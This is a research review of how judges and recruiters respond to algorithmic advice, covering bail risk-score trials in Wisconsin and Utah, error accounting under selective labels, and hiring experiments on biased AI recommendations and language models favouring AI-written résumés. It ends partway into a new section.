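Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured all three ways of deciding. They trained a risk tool on 47,141 felony defendants released before trial, about 30% of whom were rearrested or missed a hearing. The tool used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race or gender. It was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.67, much like the tools courts use. Each of the 554 participants read 25 defendant profiles, which included race and gender, and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of ten percentage points. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw the tool's estimate.

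People who saw the tool's estimate were more accurate than people who did not, but less accurate than the tool alone. More confident participants tended to do worse. Participants' opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been.

Green and Chen measured the tool's influence by dividing the change in participants' average estimate by the gap between the tool's estimate and the average unaided estimate. If participants estimate a defendant's risk at 40% without the tool and 50% with it, and the tool predicts 60%, its influence is 0.5. When the tool's estimate was higher than the unaided one, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. With the same 20-point gap, an influence of 0.5 for a white defendant would raise the estimate by 10 points, while the matching influence of about 0.63 for a black defendant would raise it by 12.6. Participants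 were also 36.4% more likely to go above the tool's estimate when the defendant was black.

The tool never used race, so an audit of the software alone would have missed this difference. The participants were crowdworkers, four fifths of them white, and judges may behave differently. Still, the experiment gives courts a reason to check both the score and how people use it.

Other experiments suggest that people mostly stick to their own answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing advice. Fogliato's group tested whether people would be more willing to change their answer if the AI had often agreed with them or if money was involved.

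The 493 participants judged 15 defendants, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. On the ten hardest cases, the researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the AI agreed with the participant nine times, five times or once. Only some participants learned the outcomes. Everyone then judged 15 more defendants, without feedback. For these, some earned 36 cents for correctly predicting rearrest and 18 cents for correctly predicting no rearrest, some had the opposite rates, and the rest earned 27 cents for any correct answer.

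Neither treatment had a clear effect on reliance. Before seeing the AI's output, participants predicted rearrest for 57% to 59% of defendants regardless of which answer paid more, although the true rate was 40%. Feedback did affect reliance. Among people whose AI had mostly disagreed with them, those who had been told the outcomes went on to match its predictions 66% of the time, compared with 76% for those who had not. These figures measure only agreement with the AI, so the lower rate may or may not be an improvement.

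Without feedback, people also became more confident when the AI had agreed with them more often, even though agreement did not indicate that either was right. A judge could become falsely confident in the same way when a score matches her first impression. The lack of other effects is weaker evidence, because the experiment had about 27 participants in each of its 18 conditions after 43% of the original sample had failed the attention checks.

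In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets, one of them on rearrest. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These figures are averages over tasks as different as judging skin cancer and fake hotel reviews, but they are consistent with underreliance on AI. Hiding the AI's answer and asking a second person to decide whenever the first person and the AI disagreed worked better overall than ordinary advice, but worse when the AI was wrong. A court using this method would need a second judge for many of its cases.

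Newer experiments have moved away from measuring accuracy. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) studies the tone of an AI's explanations. On one screen, participants see a risk score of 7 and a short explanation citing the person's eight prior offences and felony charge, then give their own score from 1 to 10. Their scores can show how much an explanation changes people's ratings, but no single score is correct for one defendant, because the police either rearrest someone or do not. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes two people, tells participants that an AI has rated one of them low risk, and asks whether rating the other high risk would be fair. This measures public opinion about risk tools, which a legislature might want to know, but not whether the tools improve decisions.

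### What a profile leaves out

A judge hears from the prosecution and the defence, and may see the defendant. Either side can dispute a fact or offer a new one, such as a job that starts on Monday or a threat to a witness. Some of this information helps prediction, and some, like a defendant's manner in court, may only distract. The profiles used in experiments contain neither kind, so the experiments can't test how well a judge would tell them apart. However, real decisions may be simpler than they look. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a rule using two factors best explained about three quarters of the participants' bail decisions.

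The law also determines what a judge may consider and how sure she must be. In most experiments, the best yes-or-no prediction is "rearrest" for anyone whose risk is above 50%. That cut-off is right only if both errors are equally bad. If releasing someone who reoffends is *k* times as bad as jailing someone who would not have, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + *k*). Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the cut-off between 28% and about 6%. A judge who thinks jailing someone who would not reoffend is the worse error would need a risk above 50%. Two judges could therefore agree on a defendant's risk and still make opposite decisions without either making a prediction error.

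Predicting reoffending is also only one of a judge's aims. At sentencing, she may punish a serious crime heavily even if the offender is unlikely to repeat it, to deter others or because the offender deserves it. Before trial, her aims are narrower, but she can still choose between release, supervision, bail and jail. If an experiment covered only rearrest, researchers would count a sentence given for good legal reasons as evidence of poor forecasting.

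Finally, a judge is responsible for the consequences of her decision. She has to defend it to the people it affects, and may have to do so in public if a defendant she released hurts someone. That responsibility could make her more careful with a score, or more inclined to follow it to avoid blame. Doubling the payment for one kind of correct answer did not change what Fogliato's participants predicted, so paying participants a few cents per case does not reproduce that responsibility well.

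## Risk scores in court: what happens when judges receive them

Researchers have run randomised trials in working courts in Wisconsin and Utah. Judges received a risk score in some cases but not others, and their decisions affected whether people went home after an arrest.

### A bail hearing and the Public Safety Assessment

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person may go free until the case is over, and on what conditions. No court has found the person guilty, so the judge needs a good reason to detain them, usually a risk that they will miss a court date or commit a crime if released.

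At a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge has a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The defence lawyer may describe the defendant's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor may add details about the arrest or earlier offences. The judge then chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before leaving. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, because some people pay it, and some people with a signature bond stay in jail, for example because immigration officials want to hold them.

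The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk instrument that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges for this decision. Court staff enter the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed hearings, but not race or gender. A formula produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a hearing and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

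The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own rule for turning them into a recommendation. A defendant with identical scores in two counties can get opposite recommendations because one county tolerates more risk.

### The Dane County trial

The trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA only if the number was even. The published results cover 1,891 people from the first 12 months and count only each person's first arrest in the trial.

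| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| PSA and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

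The judge agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% of cases when given the printout. The printout therefore increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, and most of the agreement would have occurred without it.

The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the PSA printout, because two changes cancelled out. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it on 52% of defendants with the printout and 43% without it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail on 11% with the printout and 15% without it. The advice changed which defendants had to pay, and a court that monitored only its overall cash bail rate would have missed this.

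The printout may also have affected men and women differently. The judge set cash bail for 16% of women with the printout and 21% without it, and for 28% of men with it and 26% without it. Imai and colleagues call the evidence on gender suggestive, and each group included only about 200 women. They found no substantial effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions.

### Comparing errors when some outcomes are unseen

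In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (final version September 2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. They define a false negative as a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime or misses a hearing, and a false positive as cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can count the false positives directly, because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, a problem known as selective labels.

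The trial can still show how much the number of false positives changed. Cases received printouts at random, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge gives each of these people either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If the share who correctly get a signature bond rises by one point, the share who wrongly get cash bail must fall by one point.

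The counts in the 2020 article show how this works for new crimes. Without the PSA, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) received a signature bond and were not rearrested. With it, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1%), so false positives fell by 0.7 points. Researchers can count false negatives directly, and these fell from 211 (22.4%) to 202 (21.3%), or by 1.1 points. The same calculation for all three outcomes gives these changes, in percentage points of all cases:

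| Change when the judge had the PSA | New crime | Missed hearing | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | −1.1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| False positives | −0.7 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| All errors | −1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 |

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the comparison depends on only two rates that a court can observe. If both errors are equally bad, it comes down to this:

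change in all errors = 2 × change in false negatives + change in use of cash bail

For new crimes, this is 2 × (−1.07) + 0.39, or −1.7 points. A court could do the same calculation with its own records if it had randomised which cases came with advice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and found no significant improvement. But a small benefit or harm remains possible. For new crimes, the raw counts give a rough 95% confidence interval that runs from a nine-point drop in errors to a rise of between five and six points.

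The evidence also comes from one judge, who saw the PSA in only half the cases. As Raji and Liu argued, a judge who saw it every time might have paid more attention to it. In a 2024 draft of the article, the researchers called their results an illustration of the method, because the full trial had about two and a half times as many cases.

### What would happen if the algorithm decided

No case in the trial was decided by the PSA alone, but researchers know what it recommended in every case, so they can work out a range for how well it would have done alone.

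In the group without the printout, the PSA and the judge disagreed about 284 people. The judge gave 195 of them a signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail, so their behaviour on a signature bond is known. Suppose that the police rearrested 78 of them. The PSA would have avoided 78 false negatives but wrongly imposed cash bail on the other 117. The judge gave the remaining 89 people cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done with one. The two extreme possibilities set the limits:

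| Change in errors if the PSA decided | If all 89 would have offended | If none would have offended |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | +117 | +28 |
| False negatives | +11 | −78 |
| All errors | +128 | −50 |

In this example, false positives rise no matter what the 89 people would have done, but total errors could rise or fall. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges by using outcomes from both groups in the trial.

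Decisions based on the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For violent crime, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher. Because violent crime is rare, most people given cash bail under a harsher rule would not have committed a violent crime.

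These results depend on how bad each error is. According to the 2024 draft, the judge was clearly better than the PSA alone on violent crime if releasing someone who then committed a violent crime was at most about 2.9 times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. Above that ratio, the data could not show which was better. Some of the estimates of this ratio that Chouldechova cites are far higher, so many people's values fall in that uncertain range. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

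They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too chose cash bail unnecessarily far more often than the judge did. They told it to choose cash bail if the risks were "too high" without saying how high that was, so the result partly reflects the cut-off it happened to use. It also had none of the arguments from the hearing. Newer models are much more capable, but they would have the same two problems if given the same instructions and facts.

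Unnecessary detention is a serious danger partly because court records don't show it. When a judge jails someone unnecessarily, that person's clean record can look like proof that the decision worked. A court that adjusts its recommendation rule after every bad release, without estimating false positives, will tend to make the rule harsher.

### The Utah trial

In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report on a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 people in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision without a hearing. They logged into an online system and read the charges, the officer's account and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a random half of the defendants, the judge also received the PSA. The trial left out people with out-of-state records that Utah's software could not read.

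The recommendations in Utah and Dane County were about equally lenient, but the judges were not:

| | Dane County, without PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge chose release without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

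Judges' agreement with the PSA rose by about six points in both places. In Dane County, the overall use of cash bail didn't change. In Utah, the judges had been much harsher than the PSA, so moving closer to it meant releasing more people without cash bail. With samples this large, the five-point increase in releases without cash bail is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Going by the published percentages, the police rearrested about 16% of defendants within two years when judges did not have the PSA and 17% when they did, a difference that chance could explain. Utah therefore offers better evidence than Dane County that a risk instrument can reduce the use of cash bail without a large increase in crime. But the effect was modest, since the Utah judges imposed cash bail on most of the people the PSA recommended releasing.

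The PSA may have had more influence where there was no hearing, because no lawyer was there to offer competing facts. But how the judges decided before they had the PSA probably mattered more, since agreement rose by the same amount in both places. To predict whether a tool will increase or reduce detention, a court should first compare the tool's recommendations with its judges' current decisions.

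### Triage scores

A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether cash bail would change it. Suppose two men have the same risk score because each has a 40% chance of rearrest if released without bail. Cash bail would lower the first man's chance to 10% but the second man's only to 38%. Imposing it on 100 people like the first would prevent 30 rearrests, while imposing it on 100 people like the second would prevent two.

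Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score", which takes account of what would happen under each possible decision. With two decisions, there are four kinds of defendant:

| Type | If released without cash bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Not rearrested | Not rearrested |
| Preventable | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
| Backlash | Not rearrested | Rearrested |
| Hopeless | Rearrested | Rearrested |

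A "backlash" case might be a man who loses his job while trying to raise bail and then starts stealing. A risk score groups him with the safe defendants because neither would offend if released without cash bail. It also groups preventable defendants with hopeless ones, although cash bail would stop only the preventable ones from offending.

In the simplest version, cash bail is worth imposing if

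(risk if released − risk with cash bail) × harm of a crime > harm of cash bail

If cash bail does a fifth as much harm as a crime, it is justified for the first man (0.30 > 0.20) but not for the second (0.02 < 0.20). Imai and colleagues also let users count regret as a further harm, for example when a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, because each person receives only one decision. The calculation requires only the average risk under each decision, but even that is hard to estimate. The researchers compared released and bailed defendants with similar files, and used a language model to account for what the police officers had written. This works only if no unrecorded reason for the judge's choice also affects the defendant's behaviour. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in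 most places, because the judges decided from files that the researchers also had. It would be much harder to defend for a live hearing, where a judge might react to something the defendant says.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers weighted different harms. The more harm they assigned to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA performed better, as expected, since its advice made judges more lenient. Taking account of crimes committed after cash bail sometimes changed which system was better, and in some cases implied that courts should use much less cash bail than they would if they followed a risk score.

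The regret costs add less than they seem to. As the article acknowledges, when there are only two possible decisions, a set of costs without regret can produce the same results. The more important change is the attention to what cash bail achieves. No judge has yet used a triage score, and the researchers have not built one for use in court. Before one could be used, a court would have to put a number on the harm it thinks detention does, which most courts have never had to do.

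### Simulated gains and real courts

Some of the strongest claims for algorithms in court come from simulations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases. Kleinberg's team estimated that courts that followed the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court.

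Kleinberg's group used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly assigns similar defendants to a strict judge, who releases 60 out of 100, and a lenient one, who releases 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 20 extra releases show how some of the people jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

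Researchers found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants. Judges were also too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people facing a serious one.

This seems to contradict the finding from Dane County that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge. One reason for the difference is that Kleinberg's model learned complex patterns from the data, while the PSA adds up points for nine factors. The studies also used different cut-offs. The simulation compared the model with judges at the same rate of detention or crime, whereas the Dane County researchers tested the county's own rule, which recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. Their result is therefore evidence against that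 rule, but it doesn't prove that the scores rank defendants worse than the judge did. The simulation also covered many judges, including bad ones, while the judge in Dane County may have been unusually good.

Rambachan reanalyzed the data Kleinberg used and also reached a more cautious conclusion. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases where these judges made such mistakes was better than leaving those cases to them, but whether it should replace them in every case depended on how one valued the different errors.

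None of the judges in these simulations had received the model's advice, so the estimates assume perfect compliance. That assumption mattered in Virginia, which introduced a tool in the early 2000s to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that full compliance would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. According to *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023), they found that the tool had no detectable benefit for public safety or imprisonment in practice.

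One reason was that the judges had aims other than predicting reoffending. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores, but the judges tended to be more lenient with them. Pruss (2023) notes in *Ghosting the Machine* that full compliance with the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences. A judge who overrides the tool to give a 19-year-old another chance has therefore not necessarily misjudged the risk.

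Other field studies look more favourable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. For instance, if a court introduces a tool along with other reforms, comparing the years before and after can't separate the tool's effects from those of the other reforms. The randomised trials avoid this problem and deserve more weight, although they cover only the PSA, in five counties.

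### Overrides and racial disparities

Judges, like the crowdworkers in Green and Chen's experiment, can respond to the same tool differently depending on a defendant's race. Albright found that judges in Kentucky rejected a risk tool's lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool was part of an effort to reduce the use of bail, but according to Pruss's summary of the results, racial disparities grew and the total number of releases did not increase. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-risk white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score. Racial disparities increased in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence.

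Suppose a judge releases 70% of white defendants and 60% of black defendants who would not reoffend. A new tool recommends releasing 80% of both groups. If the judge follows it only for white defendants, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 20. Ge and colleagues prove that advice cannot widen the gap, whichever recommendations the judge follows, if it meets three conditions. For every type of defendant, the advice must be at least as lenient as the judge towards the disadvantaged group and no more lenient towards the other group. The gap in the advice must be no larger than the judge's. Recommending release for 65% of both groups would meet these conditions in the example.

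The conditions that provide this protection also rule out the tool that recommends 80%, which could lead to more releases in both groups. Even if the judge followed that tool only for white defendants, black defendants would be no worse off than before in absolute terms. Someone who wants fewer people in jail may therefore prefer it, while someone who cares most about equal treatment may still prefer the 65% tool. Ge and colleagues also show that it can be impossible for advice to be fair in itself, safe against selective compliance and more accurate than the judge all at once.

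The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found no substantial change in racial differences, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of unequal effects by race. These results do not cancel out the findings from Kentucky and Virginia, because the trial involved only one judge, who cannot represent the judges of a whole state, and the review reported that there were few good studies. A court should therefore record how often judges override each recommendation for defendants of different races.

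### Advice that judges ignore

Pennsylvania introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2020, but judges hardly used it. Pruss interviewed 23 people about the tool, including 15 judges. Only two judges said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did. Another judge could not believe that the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervisor during the interview. The state's sentencing commission also found no effect in its own data.

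The judges' main complaint was that the tool gave them no useful information. The commission had stopped showing judges the risk score after critics warned that it would increase racial bias. The final version showed "Additional Information" if a defendant's risk was either low or high, and "NA" if it was in between. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report before sentencing. But judges already had firm habits about when to order these reports, and nearly half of those interviewed did not find the reports helpful. A report could also take 60 days or more, during which a low-risk defendant might have to wait in jail.

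Only 17% of the judges Pruss contacted agreed to an interview. She thinks those who agreed probably knew more about risk tools than other judges did. If so, other judges may have used the tool even less. Most of the judges she interviewed were not hostile to data, and many wanted more of it, such as evidence on how different sentences affect reoffending. A slight majority supported using risk tools at some stage of a criminal case.

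Courts rarely check whether the advice their judges ignore was good. In Dane County, the judge overrode the PSA less often when given the printout, but the researchers found no clear sign that the remaining overrides were more accurate. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that human oversight is working.

Angelova and colleagues looked more closely at overrides by 62 judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and seemed to make better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. These judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although such an address was a poor predictor of how people would behave. A court could look for such patterns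 by asking judges to record their reasons for each override. But it would see how people behaved after release only for those it released, so it would still need random assignment or differences between judges to find out who had stayed in jail unnecessarily.

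## Job screening: how recruiters respond to biased recommendations

Selective labels affect hiring as well as bail. A judge decides each defendant's case, but hiring software can reject an applicant before anyone reads the application.

Employers usually screen a pool of applicants, interview a shortlist and make an offer. During screening, AI can score each applicant, rank them all or filter out everyone below a cut-off. All three can have the same effect, because a recruiter who has time for 20 applications and starts at the top of a ranked list of 200 won't read the other 180. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

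### What a shortlist hides

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and ten of each would do it well. The software passes 20 applicants to the recruiter.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Shortlisted | 15 | 5 |
| Suitable people on the shortlist | 9 (60%) | 3 (60%) |
| Suitable people removed | 1 | 7 |

The software has removed seven of the ten suitable women and only one of the ten suitable men. The recruiter still has good reason to be pleased with this list, because 60% of the people on it are suitable, compared with 10% of all applicants, and the women on it are as good as the men. Even if she judges everyone on the list perfectly, she can correct only the eight false positives, because the eight false negatives are not on it.

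The employer could notice the imbalance without knowing who was suitable. The software shortlisted 5% of the women and 15% of the men, so the women's rate was one third of the men's. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below four fifths is a warning sign. Finding the suitable people the software rejected is harder. If the recruiter read 20 of the 180 rejected applications at random, she would have a 38% chance of finding none of the eight suitable applicants. She would have to combine samples from many vacancies to learn how often the software rejects suitable people.

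Participants in the main laboratory experiments on biased advice could see every candidate, including those the AI did not recommend. They could therefore correct false negatives, which a recruiter who sees only a shortlist cannot do.

### Recommendations biased by race

Wilson and colleagues recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific and got usable data from 528 of them. They did not look for recruiters, though 39% of the participants reported a little experience of hiring or managing people. Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, with four minutes per job to read five résumés and choose three people to interview.

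Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All were men, and their names and memberships in student or cultural associations indicated their race. These four were about equally qualified. The researchers had asked 40 other people to rate a larger set of work histories and used the ones with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him.

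Participants had no AI advice for the first job. For the other three, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the rate at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed it. The severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

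| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. Severe bias had a similar effect for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper.

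Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates must pick two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the two were white, so the 90% is not the share of chosen candidates who were white. When the advice was severely biased in favour of white candidates, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%. Without advice, each of the four had about a 75% chance.

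The four candidates were equally qualified, so the experiment does not show that people would pick a weaker candidate on the AI's advice. Using a recommendation to break a tie is reasonable if there is no reason to distrust it. Participants also had little chance to discover the bias, because each saw only three sets of recommendations, and recommending two white men for one job does not prove bias. A recruiter who used the software for a year would have far more evidence, but to detect the bias she would have to keep count of whom it recommended.

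Participants were even-handed without AI, which may also make the software look worse than it would in practice. Wilson's group cites a 2004 field experiment in which résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Where recruiters already discriminate, a biased AI might change their decisions less than it did here, and a neutral one might help.

The AI influenced even people who had a low opinion of it. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates reduced the share who favoured those candidates for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. Among participants who said the advice was unimportant to them, severe bias shifted choices by 4 points when it fitted racial stereotypes and by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist the biases they find most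 obvious. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants gave their opinions only after making their choices.

An implicit association test measures how quickly a person links a racial group with high or low status. Participants who took one before screening chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. University of Washington (2025) suggests that companies could reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training. This result is weak support for that suggestion, because none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. The 13% is also an average across all kinds of AI advice, including no advice, so it does not show that the test made anyone better at resisting the AI.

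### Gender gaps with different models

In an earlier experiment, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) used a task with right answers (*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*). Mechanical Turk workers read eight real professional biographies, four from each of two easily confused occupations, such as surgeon and physician. They had to pick the four people who belonged to one named occupation. Half the biographies in each occupation were women's.

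Some workers had no help. Others saw picks from a neural network, from a simpler model based on which words a biography contained, or from a random choice labelled as AI. Workers without help found 52% to 61% of the right people, depending on the occupation. With the neural network they found 61% to 70%, and with the word-based model 66% to 75%. The models alone found 78% to 89%, so there was no complementary performance.

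Peng's group measured bias as the percentage of women in an occupation who were picked minus the percentage of men in it who were picked. The table gives this gap in percentage points for three of the six occupations, and an asterisk marks statistically significant gaps.

| | Paralegal | Surgeon | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers alone | +9* | −6 | +10* |
| Neural network alone | +11* | −7* | +3 |
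| Workers with neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Word-based model alone | +23* | −16* | +4 |
| Workers with word-based model | +15* | −16* | +7 |
| Workers with random picks | +7 | −13* | +3 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced human bias and the word-based model increased it. The first claim is fairly well supported, since workers with the neural network had no significant gender gap in any occupation. The evidence for the second is weaker, because workers who saw random picks with no significant gender gap still favoured male surgeons by 13 points. The word-based model may therefore account for only a small part of the 16-point gap.

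The workers also accepted more of the word-based model's mistakes. When it was wrong, their choices matched its picks 70% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network. Both ranges include mistakes that workers would have made anyway. The screen looked the same in every condition and gave no explanations, so the difference must come from the picks. Peng's group suggests that people found the word-based model's picks easier to understand. For instance, if a professor's biography mentions teaching several times, both the model and a hurried reader might take her for a schoolteacher.

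### Experiments with hiring professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with professionals rather than crowdworkers. The 1,411 participants worked in Italy and Germany, half in human resources (HR) and half in banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

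One group decided without AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third had an AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many points the AI gave for being male or German.

The professionals followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet the biased AI still influenced their choices, despite the warning. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the biased AI they favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

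Gaudeul's participants responded much less to advice than Wilson's did. They had a short table of facts about each applicant, had just stated their own preferences and had money at stake. Wilson's participants had four minutes, five résumés and no strong reason to prefer any of the qualified candidates. People probably rely on a recommendation most when they have no firm view themselves, which is often the case for recruiters when many applicants seem similar.

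Better AI may also make recruiters less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés with help from AI of varying quality. According to Harvard's summary, recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended. With higher-quality AI, experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones.

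### When language models judge AI-written résumés

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to read résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model favors its own writing over a person's. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common, removed the summary at the top of each, and had a model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The same model then compared the two summaries and chose the one it rated stronger. Both described the same person, so qualifications could not explain the choice.

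Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than human-written ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points. Some of this gap could reflect better writing, so Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé. The larger models still chose their own summaries more often, by 67 to 82 points. The gap was largest for GPT-4o, which chose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Xu and colleagues also had 18 people compare summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The three models tested this way usually chose their own summary even when people preferred the human one.

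Neither control fully accounts for quality. A summary can be better in ways that word counts don't measure, such as leading with the right achievement, and only three people judged each pairing of sources. But differences in quality are unlikely to explain all of a bias this large.

"Self-preference" may not be the best name for this bias, because only DeepSeek-V3 consistently preferred its own summaries to other AI models' summaries, by 12 to 16 points after adjustment. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 showed little preference either way. An applicant may therefore gain most of the advantage by using any capable model, and the people at a disadvantage are mainly those who write their own résumés.

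Xu's group also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates each had one human-written and one AI-written résumé, and a model shortlisted four of the ten. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. No recruiters took part, but a recruiter who received only the four shortlisted résumés could not have known which candidates were left out.

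Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a résumé reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 61 and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Taking a majority vote with two small models reduced the biases further, to 30 and 23. But replacing the small models with two coin flips would have cut GPT-4o's bias to 41, because the coins would outvote it a quarter of the time, whatever it chose. Before adopting the vote, an employer should check that it still picks the better candidates.

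### HR staff and job seekers with a fairness tool

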